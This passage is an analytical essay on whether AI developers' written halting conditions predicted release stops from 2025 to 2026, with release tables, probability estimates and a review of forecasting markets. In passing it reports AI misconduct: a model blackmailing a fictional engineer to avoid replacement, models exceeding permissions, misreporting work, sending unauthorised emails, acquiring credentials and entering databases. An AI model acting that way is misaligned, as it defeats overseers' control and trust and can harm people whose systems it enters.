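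Which outside developers matter depends on how long the halt lasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. If American companies reached a joint limit and needed four months to meet the milestone, no Chinese developer would be likely to reach the limit in that time. If they needed ten months, one might reach it with three or four months still to go, and the American companies would again be under pressure to use competitor clauses. Amodei also writes, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

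ChinaTalk argues that the available time may be longer than the gap suggests, because Chinese developers learn from new American models and would have fewer to learn from during a halt. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The argument is strongest if the companies also stop releasing new models to the public. If only training were limited, the companies could still release models below the limit, and Chinese developers could learn from those.

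## How well the conditions predicted the outcomes

Between May 2025 and November 2026, a written halting condition clearly required a release stop only once, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI delayed and restricted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also stopped five other releases that their conditions allowed, or at least did not clearly forbid. The table lists these cases and the releases that went ahead. It also includes Model 2, which does not count as a release stop because Anthropic never planned to sell it.

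| Model | Date | Condition in force | Threshold judged crossed? | Did the text require a stop? | General release | How long the stop lasted | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Treated as crossed (weapons) | No | Went ahead | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Treated as High (biology) | No | Went ahead | – | – |
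| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Google, before version 3 | No, alert level only | No | Went ahead | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Treated as High (cyber) | No | Went ahead | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | No | No | Restricted | 8–12 weeks, until a comparable public model | Cyber abilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | High again, not Critical | No | Restricted, then delayed | About 13 days | Government request |
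| Model 2 | August 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | No | No | None planned | – | Exploratory model |
| GPT-6 Astra | August–September 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, Critical (cyber) | Yes | Delayed, with hacking abilities restricted | Probably under 27 days | Cyber abilities and security repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | No rating published | No | Cancelled | 17–47 days' extra wait for a successor | Misreported its work, exceeded permissions |
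| Gemini 4 Argon | September–October 2026 | Google, version 3.1 | No, but possibly close | Unclear | Restricted, then delayed | 13 days | Testing and feedback |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October–November 2026 | Google, version 3.1 | None announced | Unclear | Restricted, then delayed | 13 days | Testing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, High (AI self-improvement) | No | Went ahead | – | – |

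### Counting crossings and stops

Five of these models were the first from their company to cross a particular threshold, or to be treated as having crossed it: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Only GPT-6 Astra's crossing led to a stop, which combined a delay with a restriction. The companies released the other four with added safeguards.

The six release stops involved Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Only the GPT-6 Astra stop clearly followed from a written condition.

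The conditions therefore correctly predicted one stop, missed five, and gave no false alarms. They also correctly implied no stop for the other five releases. A forecaster who applied them exactly would have been right about 6 of the 11 releases, compared with 5 for one who always predicted a release. Both scores would be higher if the table covered all releases, because it includes every stop known to outsiders but omits many ordinary launches.

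The share of stops that followed from a condition depends heavily on how one reads Google's framework. If Google's reviewers held back Argon and Carbon because they found the risk of a general release unacceptable, the framework required both delays, and the share rises to 3 in 6. Adding GPT-6.1 Astra, on the argument that OpenAI had not "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks, would make it 4 in 6, though that reading would not have helped anyone forecast.

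### The chance of a delay longer than a month

Laplace's rule of succession uses an event's record so far to estimate how likely it is to happen on the next trial. If the event has happened k times in n trials, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that before the first trial every underlying rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

As far as outsiders know, none of the five declared crossings (n = 5) has delayed a general release by more than a month (k = 0). Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 1/7, or about 14%, that the next one will. The table shows how changing one of the choices behind this estimate affects it.

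| Change | k | n | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 1/7, or 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra's delay exceeded a month | 1 | 5 | 2/7, or 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview counts as a crossing | 1 | 6 | 2/8, or 25% |
| Anthropic's November announcement counts as a crossing | 0 | 6 | 1/8, or 13% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol count as further crossings | 0 | 8 | 1/10, or 10% |

Reclassifying GPT-6 Astra alone doubles the estimate. OpenAI wrote only of delays over "several weeks". The release slipped by more than a month only if OpenAI had planned to launch before 3 August. That is unlikely, because it was still running the tests that led to its warning in the first week of August.

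The case for reclassifying Mythos Preview is stronger, because it met Anthropic's new-weapons threshold on a very literal reading. But Anthropic restricted it because of its hacking abilities, so meeting that threshold would not have caused the delay. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, but this referred to the company's overall progress, not a particular model. The last row counts each later High rating as a new test, although OpenAI could reuse most of its safeguards.

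The starting assumption matters about as much as any single case. Under the rule, the chance of a long delay before the first trial is 1/2, which is high for a decision that costs a company money. A more sceptical forecaster might start as if ten earlier crossings had led to one long delay. Adding the five real cases, none of which led to a long delay, would then give 1/15, or about 7%. The record is also consistent with a much higher rate. If 30% of crossings led to long delays, there would still be a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing none in five.

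For a delay, restriction or cancellation of any length, k is 1 and the estimate is 2/7, or 29%.

### Why the estimates are fragile

The rule of succession treats the crossings as repeated trials of the same process, but OpenAI made four of the five decisions. Calculated separately for each company, the estimated probability of a long delay is 1/6 for OpenAI and 1/3 for Anthropic. Anthropic's is higher only because one case moves the estimate less far from 1/2 than four do. OpenAI and Anthropic also account for four of the six stops, Google accounts for the other two, and no other developer appears in the table.

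Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and its three rows each fall under a different one. OpenAI's six rows all fall under its April 2025 text, which makes them easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific. They warned that unless companies publish a changelog and give reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening.

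Outsiders also never learn of some decisions. Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not intend to release the model, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*. If a company drops a model early, it may never run the tests that would show the model had crossed a threshold, and the model would be missing from both counts. Adding one unseen crossing that was followed by a long delay would raise the estimate from 1/7 (14%) to 2/8 (25%).

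Companies also choose when to declare a crossing. In four of the five cases, the public learned of the crossing at launch, when the company had already judged its safeguards sufficient. In the fifth, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced its doubts 27 days before the release. If companies wait to declare a crossing until their safeguards are ready, crossings without a stop will be overrepresented in the record.

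### Other warning signs

Several other signals might have predicted the stops, including some that the frameworks mention only in passing or not at all.

A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began a broader change in how AI companies thought about safe scaling. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that by then OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites in ways its researchers said they should not have. Rai adds that an experimental model had got into an Australian health database.

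But OpenAI released five other models between September and November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 after disclosing incidents of its own. The company with more incidents was also not the one that slowed down. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models in cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for only two, yet OpenAI paused work that August while Anthropic said it had no need to.

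Poor alignment results led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders learned of them only from the cancellation. Anthropic released two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, despite similar results. In one test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer in 84% of runs to avoid replacement. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes Claude Opus 4.6 sending unauthorised emails to finish tasks and aggressively acquiring login credentials. This resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions, though the reports don't show whether Opus 4.6 did so as often.

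The public learned of the administration's request over GPT-5.6 Sol only when the restricted release began. The executive order of 2 June was an earlier warning, but companies have since stopped five releases and gone ahead with at least seven others, so knowing that a review process exists does not help much in predicting which releases will stop.

After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, a forecaster could have taken a rival's caution as a warning that other companies would stop releases too. That approach would have predicted the five later stops, but it would also have wrongly predicted one for every later release that had none. General reasoning about competition was not reliable either. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a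 disadvantage, but eight days later OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra.

A shortage of computing power may have contributed to the restriction on Mythos Preview. But companies rarely publish how much spare capacity they have, so outsiders could hardly have used it to predict the restriction before launch.

Companies' statements about a coming model's abilities were more informative than the halting conditions. Anthropic warned of Mythos Preview's cyber risks in a draft that leaked, and OpenAI warned of GPT-6 Astra's in its August announcement. But both companies gave similar warnings before Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, which they released on schedule as far as outsiders could tell.

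The table compares these signals with the halting conditions. A company's security incident counts as a signal for three months. The false-alarm counts include only releases already discussed, so the true numbers are probably higher.

| Signal | Stops flagged beforehand, out of six | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed and safeguards not ready | 1: GPT-6 Astra | 0 |
| Threshold crossed, whatever the safeguards | 1: GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
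| Warning about the model's abilities | 2: Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra | 3 |
| Recent security incident at the same company | 2: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra | At least 7 |
| Published poor alignment results | 0 | At least 2 |
| Specific government request | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol's became public on the day) | None known |
| Government review process in place | 5: all except Mythos Preview | At least 7 |
| Rival recently restricted a model | 5: all except Mythos Preview | At least 7 |
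| Computing shortage | None clearly | Unknown |

The full halting condition produced the fewest false alarms but missed most of the stops. Predicting a stop after either a company warning or a recent security incident would have caught three of the six stops, but with at least ten false alarms.

A forecaster could also use the recent rate of stops instead of the individual signals. Since the executive order, this rate has been at most 5 in 12 (42%) for the releases counted here, whereas Mythos Preview was the only known stop in the previous year. Most of the recent stops lasted about two to four weeks or left a model available to selected users, so the higher rate doesn't make a long delay much more likely.

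### Forecasts made before the events

Few forecasters asked in advance whether a leading company would withhold a model. Most public forecasting questions were about thresholds, or about pauses in training and research, and usually only a small group of people answered them.

Two forecasting questions about thresholds relied directly on the companies' frameworks. One was Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a market where people bet play money on whether the announcement would come before the end of 2025. It stood at 72% in April 2025, a month before Claude Opus 4 launched, and reached 89% after the launch, but its creator put off settling it. The question required an announcement "without hedging", and a trader pointed out that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold.

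Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked whether OpenAI would report a model "having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by 31 December 2025. Nine forecasters put the chance at 40%, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024). The question was also part of a survey that drew 421 respondents between November 2024 and January 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework the question referred to, so the organisers could no longer settle it or a similar question about persuasion, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Three months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so anyone who had expected a High rating was broadly right.

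On 30 September 2023, eleven days after Anthropic published its first policy, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether each of several AI companies would pause any of its models before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities". Fifty-two people made forecasts, and Metaculus resolved the question as No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In March 2024 Metaculus opened another question, on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that they were "pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons". Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) shows an estimate of 2.5% from 85 forecasters, which had fallen to 0.1% by October 2025. No company is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce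 a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question, stood at 12% at one point, which suggests that small play-money markets can overestimate unlikely events.

Only one of the pause questions tested a halting condition directly. That question was whether Anthropic's security commitments, as they stood on 28 October 2023, would "cause them to pause scaling for at least one month". The probability on Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them* was 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. The market's creator and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, were to decide the answer together, with five other people as backups if they disagreed.

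One trader in the Manifold market argued that the policy required nothing of Anthropic until after it had developed an ASL-3 model. Another thought Anthropic might well pause for a month or two and make only a token effort to improve safety, but put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%. The market's creator said that if Anthropic rewrote its commitments, the new ones would count only if they were roughly stricter than the old. Anthropic applied ASL-3 without announcing a pause and dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, so nothing in the public record supports settling the market as Yes.

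Real-money traders on Kalshi, a prediction exchange, did worse with the question "Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027?" The market opened on 19 December 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* records a trader's complaint that the question was odd because companies routinely delay models over safety concerns. In early June 2026 the price implied a 10% chance, and trading over the previous day totaled only $4, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027*.

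Two months later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on Astra. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract covers any of four companies that "have paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons, so OpenAI's pause appears to qualify, provided the exchange accepts the evidence. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If the outcome is Yes, a 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But a company can pause training without stopping a release, so even a correct forecast here would have been little help in predicting when the public would get the model.

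Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* was closer to the subject, because its terms included delaying a product release for safety reasons before 2027. Its probability stood at 25%, but only three people had traded. The company also had to have a market value above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion, so it is unclear whether a private company such as OpenAI would qualify.

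Surveys and published scenarios add little. The expert survey cited in *Coordinated Pausing* asked what companies ought to do, not what they would do. Kokotajlo and Alexander, in *AI 2027*, describe one possible path from AI agents to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027, but one scenario does not give the odds that a company will withhold a particular model. In August 2026, 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* suggested that Anthropic was repeating with Model 2 the sequence that had led from Mythos Preview to a public model, but it gave no probability or date, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

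Past scepticism is hard to score unless it was written down in advance. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said he had been right to call the policy empty. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had written this beforehand.

The best-documented forecast of a release came after OpenAI had warned that Astra might be Critical. On 19 August 2026, 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), citing Yahoo Finance, reported that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave the model a 59% chance of release by 15 September and a 72% chance by the end of the month. The end-of-September estimate had fallen only about six points since July, when it was about 78%. Traders on Myriad, another prediction market, gave a 39% chance of a release between 31 August and 6 September.

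OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The 72% forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.72)² = 0.08, much better than Kalshi's. The traders may have given the framework little thought or expected OpenAI to get its safeguards ready quickly. Either way, they did not take the clause requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" as a sign of a long delay.
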